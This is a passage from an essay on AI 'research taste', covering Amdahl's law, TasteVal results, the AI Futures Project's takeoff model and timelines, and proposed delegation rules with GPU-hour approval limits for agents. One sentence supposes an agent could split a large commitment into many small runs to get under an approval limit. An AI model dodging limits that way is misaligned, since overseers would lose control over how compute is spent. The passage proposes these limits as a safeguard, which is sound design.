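This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall speed. Suppose a project takes nine weeks of coding and experiments and one week of human decisions. If agents make the nine weeks of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, more than half of it spent on decisions. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly argues in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that research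 gets held up wherever models have worse judgment or can't check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

Even if good judgment became easy to obtain, a person or an AI system would still have to choose which experiments to run, and each poor choice would waste compute that had become more valuable.

### Costly mistakes and slow feedback

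A third view is that people will keep the choice of problems and the largest commitments, because mistakes there waste a lot of resources and take a long time to show. Agents' abilities fit this view. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they do much worse when a task needs strategic judgment. On TasteVal, hiding the score cut the models' efficiency by about half.

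Slow feedback is a problem for people too. A research leader who picks one major direction a year sees at most 20 outcomes in 20 years, and never learns what the rejected directions would have produced. There is little direct evidence that experienced leaders choose problems well, but agents haven't yet shown they can choose better.

There are stronger reasons to keep these choices with people for now. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Ten independent research leaders who each have a 20 percent chance of overlooking a promising direction will almost never all overlook it, but ten copies of a model with that same chance and identical judgment could all miss it 20 percent of the time. Some large decisions also involve aims that no experiment measures. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended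 for deployment. The pause gave up research progress for safety, and researchers can't use a validation score to decide how much progress to give up.

### How the AI Futures Model uses taste

These disagreements matter a great deal for forecasts of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the main model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on coding labor and compute. A human researcher at the 99.9th percentile is modeled as having 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI taste rises with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As AI systems in the model surpass more human researchers in taste, they take over those researchers' choices.

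If $S$ is software efficiency, $T$ taste and $X$ experiment throughput, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}\propto S^{1-\beta}\,T\,X$$

where $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Suppose taste doubles $m$ times for every doubling of effective compute. If hardware and throughput stay fixed, each doubling of software efficiency takes $2^{\beta-m}$ times as long as the one before. When $m$ is greater than $\beta$, the doublings keep getting faster because of improving taste alone, which the project calls a taste-only singularity.

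For example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If $m$ is 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes three months, and if $m$ is 0.8, it takes four years. A small difference in how fast taste improves therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Physical limits would eventually end the acceleration.

Nobody had measured how fast taste improves, so the project had to set the rate by judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that estimate with TasteVal's rate since December 2025. They started from the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, used for the August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Capability here means a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and superintelligence means AI far beyond the best people at nearly everything.

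| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The results depend on three assumptions: that the recent rate will continue, that it also holds in frontier research with many large experiments running at once, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since agents have the weakest record at choosing problems. The measured rate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure.

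The level of taste this implies for Opus 5.5 is another reason for caution. If TasteVal's experts are typical of the researchers in the AI Futures Model, the best of three would have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of three, which would put it in roughly the top 0.3 percent of researchers. Few people who work with these models would rank it that high, probably because researchers use much of their taste on problems without a quick, clear score.

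Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their rate to the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, if AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers, algorithmic progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range of assumptions. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

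### The November update

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply on November 10, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this milestone soonest of the group, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

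The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste now gives a date of July or September 2027. The median is February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure.

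The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a small set of unusually fast simulations in a model that had just failed to predict the present. The date moves later when the simulations also have to match a slower pace in May. The uncertainty in METR's estimate affects every forecast that uses the 1.7 figure, and extra research compute may explain part of the acceleration. METR also found that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

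Simpler, deliberately conservative assumptions give a later date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* used them in February 2026, before most of the recent acceleration, and its median date for 99% automation was late 2032. A team can't plan around any one of these dates, but it can write delegation rules that change as its agents' record improves.

### Delegation rules for the invented team

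The size of a run is a good basis for deciding who approves it. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $100 and one review in ten prevents a wasted run, the review pays for itself only on runs that cost more than $1,000. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that is about 330 to 670 GPU-hours. If research compute is scarce enough to be worth five times its price, the threshold falls to between 70 and 130. The invented team could therefore use these limits:

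| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| A run of up to 100 GPU-hours within an approved plan | The agent |
| A run of 100 to 500 GPU-hours within an approved plan | The agent, after a different model has checked the design |
| A run of more than 500 GPU-hours | A named researcher |
| A plan that uses more than 1,000 GPU-hours in total | A named researcher |
| The problem, the score and each direction's budget | The team's leader |
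| The 100,000 GPU-hour production run | The company's head of research |

The limit on whole plans keeps an agent from splitting one large commitment into many small runs. It doesn't create much work for people, because the team's 134 tests and 9,880 GPU-hours fall under just three plans: the screening rounds, the factorial design with its follow-up runs, and the full-size confirmation. The software that starts the jobs should enforce the limits.

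Agents should record a forecast before each run, as the team's researchers already do to check their priors, and include the chance that the change will beat the baseline. The software should save the forecast before it assigns processors to the run. The Brier score is a simple way to score these chances. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the change beats the baseline and 0 if it doesn't. If a third of changes beat the baseline, an agent that always forecasts one third scores about 0.22. A consistently lower score shows that the agent can tell good proposals from bad ones.

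The team can then raise the limits for the kinds of work where an agent forecasts well. An agent with a good record on learning rates shouldn't get more freedom with new architectures because of it, since the skills may be different. The people who approve large runs should record forecasts too. Otherwise the team can't tell whether their approval improves the choice.

### How junior researchers can practice

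New employees at Anthropic typically begin with tasks that others specify. With experience, they receive a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. Agents now do much of the beginners' work, so newcomers have fewer chances to learn from it. They may also see less of their experienced colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

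If people accumulate taste by observing experiments, junior researchers need to see many results and commit to a view before seeing each one. They can do this without extra compute by forecasting the team's own runs. All 134 tests are available for this, and a junior researcher can compare each forecast with the agent's and with the result.

Researchers can use old projects to practice decisions whose results take months to appear. A senior researcher can show them the log up to a turning point, ask what to do next, and then reveal what happened, much as Anthropic did when it tested its models. They get feedback in an afternoon instead of waiting months, although the log shows only the path that the team took.

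Junior researchers also need to make choices with consequences. The team could give one of them 500 GPU-hours, 5 percent of its budget and enough for 25 of the smallest runs. The researcher would design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help while an agent wrote the code, the arrangement TasteVal used for its experts. For practice with larger commitments, the researcher could write a recommendation on each of the team's three plans before the person responsible decides.
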